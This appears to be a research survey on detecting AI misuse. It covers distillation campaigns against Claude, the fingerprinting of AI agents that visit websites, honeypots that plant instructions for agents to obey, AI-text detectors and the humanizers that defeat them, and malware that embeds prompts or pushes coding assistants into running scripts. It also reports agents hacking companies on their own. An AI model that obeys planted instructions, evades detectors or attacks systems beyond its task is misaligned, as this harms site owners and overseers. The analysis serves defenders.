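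Liu and colleagues also tested copiers who choose queries that resemble harmless traffic, using a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 78% in one version and 70% in another, but stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. The larger drop amounts to seven of 50 windows and may be partly chance, since the detector had averaged 94.7% over three runs against undisguised queries. Disguise more clearly reduced the copy's accuracy, which fell from 76% to 67%, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. The researchers acknowledge that a more determined copier might do better.

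### How far the public datasets resemble live traffic

Only one of the 14 pairings used real chatbot conversations as its harmless traffic, and those were all about medicine. The others used public collections of film reviews, news stories, social media posts or quiz-like questions, each meant for a single task. Most of the copying queries were designed to copy small language models that do one such task. Anthropic's disclosures instead concern the copying of reasoning, programming and tool use.

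The 0.3% false-positive rate is the result least likely to hold up in practice. The researchers drew their harmless test windows at random from the same dataset they used to set the threshold, but a real customer's queries are not a random sample of everybody's. An insurer that sends 1,500 claims to be summarised produces a window far more uniform than the service's overall traffic, and the detector would probably flag it for the same reason it flags a copier. The 0.3% rate is more plausible for windows that pool many customers' queries, but those windows also dilute a copier's queries the most.

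Live traffic also changes when a service launches a product or wins a large customer, so old reference data goes out of date. The tests provide less evidence than fifty independent windows would. Fifty windows of 1,500 queries require 75,000 queries, and the smaller datasets could not supply that many without reusing some, so the windows were not independent.

### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

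In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it named seven companies in the distillation chapter of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May–July |
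| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | – | no figure |

In February, Anthropic cited signals that included huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few abilities. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. In September, Anthropic described a fixed instruction that Alibaba added to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. One group of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses.

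Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is an average of about 55 each, far too few to fill a window of 1,500. Pooling all customers' traffic would not have solved the problem either. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which would be a twentieth of the total only if the service handled about 60 million a day or fewer. The test would work best on a group of connected accounts. Anthropic looks for accounts in the same reselling network and then tries to identify the organisation behind them.

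Some of the copying involved genuinely ordinary requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations through Claude. A test like MMD has little to detect in text written by real programmers. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it never sent those requests itself.

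### How much they collected before anyone stopped them

Anthropic did not give start dates for the February campaigns, so outsiders cannot calculate how long they went undetected. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

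*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in a letter about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts. The letter was dated June 10 and covered April 22 to June 5, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had therefore identified the campaign within seven weeks of the first activity it described.

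But the September figure of 151 million exchanges for May to July includes at least 122 million that were not in the June count. Either they came later or Anthropic had not yet recognised them. When Anthropic banned the first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. DeepSeek's count also rose about 80-fold between the two disclosures, though part of that rise may reflect better detection.

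### Evidence for who was responsible

In its February disclosure, Anthropic named the companies with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its published product plans. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic has published only its conclusions, not the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports restricting chip exports to China.

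In the September chapter, Anthropic again claims high confidence but explains less about how it identified each company. Some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which complicates attribution. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that US agencies have warned that intermediaries automatically scramble user metadata, one of the main kinds of evidence Anthropic relied on in February.

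Accusations from OpenAI and three US agencies give some support to Anthropic's. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies and dated the activity back to late 2024. The agencies may have drawn on the AI companies' own records, so their advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

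The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June accusation. The article quoted Tian Feng, who once ran a research institute at SenseTime and who argued that distillation is common across the industry and that the charge was meant to hold China back. Distillation is common, but that does not answer the claim about fake accounts. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply to an enquiry made outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). The same article notes that China's commerce ministry had called the US agencies' claims groundless. When the US government accused Moonshot in July, China insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to *Why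 China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

A Chinese regulator may be able to check whether DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, because the companies' own systems may hold records of any forwarded requests. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the country's internet regulator was investigating whether the two companies had sent sensitive user data to Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported that the regulator had summoned all seven companies but had not decided on any penalty by September 22.

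### What the copier gained

A count of exchanges does not measure how much the copier's model improved. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the improvement depends partly on how many replies the copier obtains and how much computing power it has for training, and the copied service can observe only the replies. Not all of the replies may become training data. Moonshot used Claude's answers to serve customers and kept at least some of them. Zhipu used most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems. That help could improve Alibaba's models without copying anything, and it would look like ordinary programming.

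Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation produced significant improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a copied model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. The September chapter gives no measurements for either finding. If the second finding is right, a service cannot use the topics of the requests to infer which abilities a copier gained.

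Liu and colleagues could measure their copied model's accuracy, which was 76%, because they had trained it themselves. Outsiders can test a rival's model only after its release, and they have to be sure which model is answering. 林 notes that if Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, passes a question to Claude, the quality of the answer partly reflects Claude's ability. Testers can avoid this problem when a company publishes its model's weights, because they can run the model themselves. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said copying campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Even if testers ran such a model themselves and found an exact match, they would not know how much of its performance came from copied replies and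 how much from the company's own research.

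## What websites can tell about the AI agents that visit them

When a customer of an AI service sends an agent to a website, the site can record how the agent connects, what it clicks and how it types. These records are often enough to identify the visiting program, but they contain much less evidence about why the customer sent it.

### What a site can record

Before requesting a page over an encrypted connection, a visitor's software sends an unencrypted list of the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Sites can condense this list into a short code called a JA4 fingerprint. *Crawlers*, which copy pages by following links, often use different encryption software from browsers and so produce different lists, as *When Handshakes Tell the Truth* (2026) explains. AI agents are harder to pick out because most of them operate a real browser. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're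 an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues found that agents running on a user's own computer had the same internet address as a person using Chrome there, and often the same JA4 fingerprint. Agents running in the cloud were easier to recognise, and ChatGPT Agent had a JA4 fingerprint that no other tool shared.

Each request also carries headers, short lines with details such as the browser's name and the user's preferred languages. Agents often get these slightly wrong. Kang and colleagues found that four of their six agent systems almost never sent a preferred language. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, the browser was listed as Microsoft's Edge in one header and as a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window in another. Browser Use sent impossible combinations of headers in 89% of its requests.

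The timing of requests differs because an agent has to wait while a model generates the next action. ChatGPT's agent sent its requests in short bursts separated by long pauses, while Claude's sent them quickly and at regular intervals.

A script on the page can also record mouse and keyboard activity. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students. The students' pointers moved continuously across the screen, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some agents pasted whole passages of text, and others pressed keys an average of 1 to 10 milliseconds apart, far faster than anyone can type. ChatGPT Agent pasted with Ctrl+V even when it reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Traditional crawlers usually leave no such evidence because they don't run the page's scripts.

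### A perfect score on a small site

Kang and colleagues sent each agent through seven test pages 30 times. They also recruited 30 people to visit the same pages, and ran three crawlers 30 times each. The pages included a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, and another that responded after a delay. The researchers trained a classifier made of many decision trees on 29 runs of each kind and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested every run.

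They scored the results with F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Claude, precision is the share of visits labelled "Claude" that came from Claude, and recall is the share of Claude's visits that got that label. If precision is 90% and recall is 50%, F1, which combines them, is 64%. This is below their average of 70% because a large gap between the two lowers F1. The researchers calculated F1 for each kind of visitor and averaged the results.

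| Evidence used | Average F1 | F1 for people | F1 for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Connection set-up | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Request headers | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The classifier identified every agent and every person correctly when it used all four layers. The last two rows leave out the crawlers, which the classifier could already recognise almost perfectly from their connections and headers. Gemini scored zero on those two layers because its traffic was nearly identical to Claude's and ChatGPT's.

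A site that wants to block an agent has to identify it before the visit ends. After three requests, the classifier's average F1 with all layers was just above 60%. If precision and recall were both 60%, two in five visits labelled "Claude" would come from something else, and the classifier would miss two in five of Claude's visits.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because all 30 people used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers. The high scores for people on connections and headers may largely reflect that one machine. The classifier did worse on people than on any other visitor when it used timing, which depends less on the machine. The combined score stayed at 100% without the features most closely tied to a particular machine or browser, so the result did not depend on the laptop's connection alone.

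The classifier that used mouse and keyboard data had inputs that included which pages a visitor had reached. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last test page in all 30 runs, so the classifier could separate these four agents from the people partly by the skipped page, which was a quirk of this test.

Thirty human visits are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even with no errors in 30, the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. At that rate, if one visit in 100 came from an agent, about nine in ten of the visits the classifier flagged as agents would be human.

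Wang and colleagues had a better human sample, since the students used their own computers. Their combined classifier also made no errors on a test set that would have held about 109 human visits. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.7%, or higher if repeated visits by the same students were not independent.

When they trained the classifier on shopping and forum visits and tested it on an unfamiliar task, booking flights, its F1 from behaviour alone fell from over 0.99 to 0.63. Adding browser details such as screen size and installed fonts raised it to 0.97, but the agents had run on the same few systems in every task, whereas a site on the open web would get visits from thousands of different computers. It would also get visits from agents missing from the training data, and this kind of classifier has to label each of them as one of the visitors it was trained on.

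### Updates and disguises

Fingerprints can go out of date within months. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools during a four-month study. Wang and colleagues found that most commercial agents remained stable during their experiments, but ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents.

Fingerprints can be fragile. Wang and colleagues found that Skyvern typed up to the last 20 characters of a text with individual keystrokes, about 10 milliseconds apart, but Kang and colleagues recorded almost no keystrokes. The two teams may have used different versions or settings, but a detector that relied on the keystroke pattern from the first study would have missed Skyvern's visits in the second. The keystroke delay is set in Skyvern's published code, so anyone running the program can change it.

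Fayolle and colleagues found that "stealth" modes, which are meant to make agents look human, often made them easier to detect. One such mode answered a query about notification permissions in a way no real browser does. Browser Use normally routes its cloud traffic through home internet connections, but in stealth mode 98% of its IP addresses belonged to data centres.

The researchers who tested these ready-made disguises were not trying to defeat a particular detector. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person on every layer at once would take a lot of resources, but they left testing this for later work. Running the agent in an ordinary browser on a home computer removes most of the evidence a website could get from the connection. Fayolle and colleagues found that two agents that can run this way, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence in the study when using the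 Sonnet 4.5 model, including tests designed to keep out bots.

### Decoys that attract attackers

A honeypot is a decoy server that looks vulnerable and records whoever attacks it. Its great advantage over an ordinary site is that a high share of its visits are harmful, because legitimate users have no reason to log in. Its operator can also plant tests to check whether a visitor is an AI.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) used two tests to identify AI agents. The first separates them from ordinary attack software by hiding instructions in the text that the server sends back. One message, addressed to "LLM", asked the visitor to run a meaningless command, "cat8193", before continuing. Conventional software would ignore this, but a person might try it out of curiosity, so the second test measures how fast the visitor responds. The researchers' own GPT-4o agents typically answered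 within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

The latest published counts are on Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard and run to December 2025. Of 16,629,593 interactions, 14 passed the first test and are listed as potential AI agents. Three of those also passed the timing test and are listed as confirmed. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

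Nobody has measured the error rate of these tests on real attackers. A fast human with a prepared script might pass both, and the first test misses any agent that ignores planted instructions. Developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions, so the first test probably catches a smaller share of agents than it did in 2024. The counts still suggest that AI agents made up a tiny part of the attacks on these servers. Even if the first test caught only 1% of agent interactions, there would have been about 1,400 of them, or one in every 12,000 interactions.

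A newer case suggests that the timing test is out of date. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that attacked one of Amazon's decoys. It picked out a tool offering cloud passwords within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. It averaged about one action every eight seconds, so a limit of 1.7 seconds might have classed it as human, depending on how the actions were spaced.

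In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoys that require an attacking agent to name its model and write a short record explaining the change it wants to make before it can get the passwords it is after. The decoys do not depend on the agent obeying planted instructions. The researchers check the stated name first and use writing style if the name is missing or invalid. This identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. When the researchers told agents to give false names, writing style still provided useful evidence.

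The decoys also test the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model by replacing them with a mask. If an agent tries to log in with the mask, the decoy's operator learns that the agent's harness hides passwords. Other tests measure how long the harness waits for a slow reply and whether it runs several commands at once. Together, the tests correctly identified which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92% of runs.

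Attackers can adapt to decoys too. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attack agent given a list of clues recognised honeypots 97% of the time, up from 19% without it. An agent that recognises a decoy can leave before providing much evidence.

### Agents that identify themselves

Website operators have long asked automated visitors to state their names in a header, but any program can give a false name. In a newer system, Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key, and the agent signs its requests with a matching secret key. The site uses the published key to check the signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, requires each signature to cover the site's address and the times the signature was created and expires, so a copied request would not work on another site or after the signature had expired.

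Companies began signing and checking agents' requests before the standard was ready. The IETF's working group adopted its first draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), in September 2026. By then, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, OpenAI was signing its agents' requests, Amazon's AgentCore service signed by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai were checking signatures. The directory still describes the system as niche on the open web. Google signs only some of its automated traffic, according to NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes*. Small operators face an extra obstacle because the drafts expect each of them to host its own directory of keys (Singh, 2026).

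Signing is voluntary, so it mainly identifies honest operators. Someone planning fraud can leave the signature out, and a site can't block all unsigned visitors without blocking humans too. Older forms of self-identification have the same weakness. When Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's free blocking tools, only one of seven agents, Manus, failed to complete the tasks. Manus was listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the tools probably blocked it because it identified itself.

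Signatures can still make harmful agents easier to find by reducing the number of visits from unidentified agents. Suppose a site receives 1,000 agent visits, one of them harmful, and 900 of the harmless ones are signed. One in 100 of the unsigned agent visits is then harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all agent visits. The site would still need fingerprinting to tell those 100 visits from human ones. It would also have to watch the signed agents because, as Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) points out, a verified agent can do things the site doesn't want.

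### From identity to purpose

Suppose an agent buys 40 concert tickets. Its user may be a tout planning to resell them, or a teacher taking a class. The user may have asked for four tickets and the agent made a mistake. Or the agent may have followed an instruction to buy more that somebody planted on a web page. The agent would have the same fingerprint in all four cases, and a valid signature would not distinguish them either.

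A site can start judging whether a visitor's purpose is harmful by looking at its conduct. An agent that tries thousands of stolen passwords is attacking the site, and the operator can block it without knowing whether AI is involved. A suspected break-in might be an authorised security test, but the site's owner can check whether anyone commissioned one. Buying tickets to resell is harder to identify because the purchase itself isn't abusive. Resale listings for the same seats would be good evidence against the buyer, as would similar purchases at other sites with the same payment details.

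The AI provider may have better evidence than the website because it can connect the visit to an account and the requests made from it. In one hacking campaign, OpenAI confirmed to investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account linked to the campaign, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

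To establish that an agent departed from its instructions, an investigator needs those instructions and a record of what the agent read and did afterwards. In the ticket example, a request for four tickets would rule out the tout and the teacher. The pages the agent had read would then help to show whether it made a mistake or followed a planted instruction. The user's account is less reliable, because a tout who has been caught has a reason to blame the agent.

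Outsiders can detect some dangerous agent activity from public records. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a web security service's scan records to find three attempted hacks by AI agents, and linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. But scan records don't contain the agents' instructions. Three outside investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to understand why its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most website operators will never get that access, but they can at least use a signed request to identify which company to ask.

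## What published text and captured code reveal about AI use

Someone who receives a phishing email or finds a malicious program on a server usually can't see the sender's account, network traffic or computer, so they can only examine the text or code for signs that AI produced it. Commercial detectors now recognise unedited AI text fairly reliably, but miss much of it once someone has disguised it. Observers can learn more from a large collection of texts, and malicious programs sometimes contain the prompts they send to a model.

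### Judging one document

Some detectors use a language model to calculate how likely each word in a text is, given the words before it. A text full of likely words has low perplexity, which suggests AI authorship because language models tend to choose likely words. A detector called Binoculars divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions are according to another, so that an unusual subject doesn't by itself make a text look human. Other detectors are classifiers trained on texts of known authorship.

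In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. They started with 306 abstracts of research papers published from 2013 to 2015, before AI could have helped write them. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract or write a new one, then ran the results through a humanizer, a program that rewrites AI text to evade detectors.

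| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| New abstract, written from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| Abstract rewritten with the article to hand | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| Abstract rewritten on its own | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| All three kinds of AI text, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% |

By the rule of three, the actual false-positive rate on such abstracts could still be as high as 1%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports low false-positive rates for both detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT's release. However, the detectors can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI". When the researchers counted GPTZero's mixed labels as AI and accepted less confident verdicts, its false-positive rate rose about tenfold.

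Detectors that researchers can run themselves did much worse in *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), which tested them on 92 short passages from US federal agencies, an AI rewrite of each, and humanized versions of the rewrites. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Binoculars and three other detectors flagged only 4–8% of the AI rewrites, so they barely distinguished the rewrites from the originals. On rewrites by models from 2026, Binoculars and another detector that relies on word probabilities did worse than guessing.

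Jev, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, performed best. When asked who produced each text, it flagged 73% of the AI rewrites and 57% of the humanized ones. But the researchers set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate using the same 92 human passages, so it depended on only four or five of them. At the obvious threshold, a 50% probability of AI, Jev wrongly flagged 24% of the human passages.

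### Editing, disguise and second languages

A flag on an edited abstract is right in the sense that AI had a hand in the wording, but a reader who takes it to mean that the named author didn't do the work would be wrong. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest authors who use AI for editing face more risk than cheats who use a humanizer. Their results support this, but they asked the AI for a rewrite that improved the prose, and correcting only the grammar might trigger fewer flags.

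A humanizer's success may not last. Karr and colleagues used version 11 of Undetectable AI, which got at least 96% of AI texts past both detectors. Wang, Zhu and Chen report that in the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard, seven commercial detectors gave the same product's rewrites an average 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for rewrites from another product, WriteHuman. The texts and settings differed from those Karr and colleagues used, so the detectors had not necessarily caught up with Undetectable AI.

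Disguising text can also damage it. Each of the 11 products on the leaderboard changed or dropped a number, a name or a quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that contained one, and WriteHuman did so in 13 of 20. Such errors would matter little in fake reviews but could ruin technical instructions.

People writing in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their sentences more predictable and could lead a perplexity detector to mistake their writing for AI text. The commercial detectors may have a different bias, since Karr and colleagues found that they gave higher scores to text with a larger share of long and academic words. The study did not test second-language writers as a group, so the absence of false positives on old abstracts is little evidence that the detectors work well for them.

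The second risk is that detectors may flag people's own work as AI text if they used AI to translate or polish it. The title of *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) suggests that this group is growing.

### A ceiling on detection

If AI text became similar enough to human text, no detector could tell them apart reliably. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves a limit on a detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random AI text above a random human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The limit is

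AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart AI text and human text are. It is the largest difference, across all properties a text might have, between the share of AI texts with that property and the share of human texts with it. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if some property separates them perfectly.

Being flagged by a detector is one such property, so recall can exceed the false-positive rate f by at most TV. The best conceivable detector has a recall of f + TV, up to a maximum of 1. AUROC is the average recall as f goes from 0 to 1. For the best detector, recall rises steadily from TV to 1 as f goes from 0 to 1 − TV, then stays at 1. The average is (1 − TV) × (1 + TV)/2 + TV, which simplifies to the limit above.

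If TV is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. No detector could then have a recall above 21% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The formula also gives the minimum TV implied by a measured AUROC. Pangram's AUROC was 0.98 in telling the 2013–15 abstracts from the versions that Gemini had rewritten on their own, which requires a TV of at least about 0.8. Jev's AUROC of 0.864 on humanized passages requires a TV of at least 0.48. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* found in its experiments that TV shrank as models improved, but these results suggest that a considerable gap between human and AI text remained in 2026. The other detectors therefore failed on the federal passages mostly because of their own limitations, not because of the ceiling on AUROC.

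The ceiling is also much higher for an observer with several texts from one source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, as long as the two kinds of text differ at all. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts. Its presence in a single post is weak evidence of who wrote it. But over 100 posts, an AI account will use the phrase about 60 times and a human account about 40 times, so a cut-off at 50 sorts about 97% of accounts correctly.

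A forum that can see everything an account has posted has this advantage, and so does an email provider that handles thousands of messages from one sender, but the recipient of a single scam email does not. The advantage also shrinks if the posts are nearly identical, if a person writes some of them, or if the offender opens a new account for each one.

### Estimating the share of AI text

An observer can estimate how much of a large collection is AI text without deciding who wrote any particular document. The usual method treats the collection as a mixture

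(1 − α)P + αQ

where P describes human writing, Q describes AI writing and α is the AI share. Researchers collect human texts from before chatbots were common and have a model write or paraphrase matching ones. They then count how often each word appears in the sentences of each set. These counts give the probability of any new sentence x under human authorship, P(x), and under AI authorship, Q(x). A computer then looks for the α that makes the whole collection most probable, by maximising the sum of

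log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x))

over all its sentences, as *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sets out.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences, and 2,000 of 100,000 new sentences contain it. That is 2%, a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%, so α, the share of sentences written by AI, is 25%. With this many sentences, random variation changes the estimate by only about two percentage points either way. Yet a sentence containing the word has only a 62.5% chance of being AI text, and a sentence without it still has a 24% chance. Guesses about single sentences would often be wrong, but the estimated share is reliable because the word's frequency in each kind of writing is known.

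*Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, tested the method on texts of known origin. The method classified single texts correctly 93.2% of the time when an estimated AI share above 50% counted as AI, while a trained classifier was right 99.7% of the time. The method is better at estimating shares, which is what it was designed to do. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the method's error was below 3.5%.

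A detector with known error rates can also provide an estimate. If it has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

α = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Karr and colleagues also ran Pangram and GPTZero on 336 abstracts published from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them and GPTZero 8.9%, but Pangram was also more sensitive. When Gemini rewrote these abstracts without seeing the articles, Pangram flagged 80.1% of the rewrites and GPTZero 48.5%. If f is still zero and the abstracts' authors used AI in a similar way, α is 18.6% based on Pangram's results and 18.4% based on GPTZero's. The estimates are this close partly by luck, since each has a margin of error of about five percentage points or more. If the authors instead had AI write whole abstracts, which are easier to detect, the estimates would fall to about 15% and 10%.

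Karr and colleagues warn that flags on recent abstracts may be false alarms, and point to large differences between subjects. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts. It flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so unless theologians' own style has changed a great deal, most of the difference probably comes from how much researchers in each subject use AI.

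All these estimates depend on reference texts that resemble the collection being studied. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* used word frequencies from computer science abstracts to study both papers and peer reviews, though reviewers write quite differently. National writing habits could also be mistaken for AI use. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) checks for this by comparing a common reference set with separate ones for each country and field, and by running the method on papers from 2021, where any substantial AI share must be an error.

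*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) uses the mixture method to decide which individual reviews had AI help, and cites an average error below 5% for the method. That figure is for estimates about a whole collection of texts, so it doesn't show how often the decisions about individual reviews are right.

### Watermarks

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. For example, the software might use a secret rule to divide the possible next words into two halves and favour one of them. In 200 words, a human writer would pick from the favoured half about 100 times, while the model might do so 140 times. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* notes that a watermark can increase the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text so much that the upper limit on a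 detector's AUROC comes close to 1.

Watermark detection works only if the developer adds the watermark and shares the rule or a tool for checking it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, and rewriting the text with an unmarked model may remove it. The absence of a watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Prompts and keys in malicious software

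Some malicious programs call an AI model while they run, for example to write new code on the victim's computer. To use a commercial service, they need a prompt and an API key, and attackers often store both in the program. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes how analysts at the security company SentinelOne searched for these prompts and keys on VirusTotal, a site that collects suspicious files. In one search, they looked for text with the structure of a particular provider's keys. In another, they looked for text that resembled a prompt, then used a small language model to judge whether its purpose was malicious.

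The search found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs that had leaked a key, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The search also found MalTerminal, a program that uses GPT-4 to write ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, and said it might be a demonstration or a security team's testing tool.

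Google had a similar problem when it searched web pages for instructions planted to hijack AI systems. Most matches came from research papers, educational posts and articles about such attacks, so it used Gemini to classify the intent of each match before people reviewed those that remained.

A prompt found in captured code can be good evidence of purpose. Google found that PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that could not yet break into a victim's device, contained a key for Gemini and a prompt asking for code to evade antivirus software. Someone who asks a chatbot about antivirus software might be researching a novel, but that explanation is very unlikely when the request is built into a program that hides itself.

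A key is useful because the provider can look up the account behind it and cancel the key. But criminals steal keys, so the account's owner may be another victim. Cancelling a key may also fail to stop the program. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before each action and can keep running if it loses access to one of them.

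An apparent call to an AI model may be something else. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, found malware that disguised its traffic as requests to an AI service.

Two malware families described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026), published in September, show how easily an analyst could misread a prompt. The criminal group TeamPCP used SANDCLOCK in March and April to steal passwords and keys from software developers, then replaced it with DUSTMAKER. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that DUSTMAKER hides files in folders used by AI coding assistants, including .claude and .cursor. Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026) explains that some of the group's files are settings that push an assistant into running the attackers' scripts.

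The group also put extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons into the comments of some malicious JavaScript files. Google thinks the aim was to make AI security scanners refuse to read the files and so miss the malicious code below. The requests were meant for the defenders' AI, but an analyst who searched for prompts might wrongly conclude that the group was using AI to develop weapons. They show only that the attackers expected their victims to use AI, not that the attackers used it themselves. Google told The Hacker News that SANDCLOCK, the group's earlier malware, contained none of these techniques, so a search for them would have missed it.

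Google found clearer evidence of AI use on a server that attackers had left exposed. The server held instruction and knowledge files for AI agents and a folder for the agent program OpenClaw (Markovic, 2026, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*). It soon became a control panel for more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets, so investigators could connect the agents to a crime.

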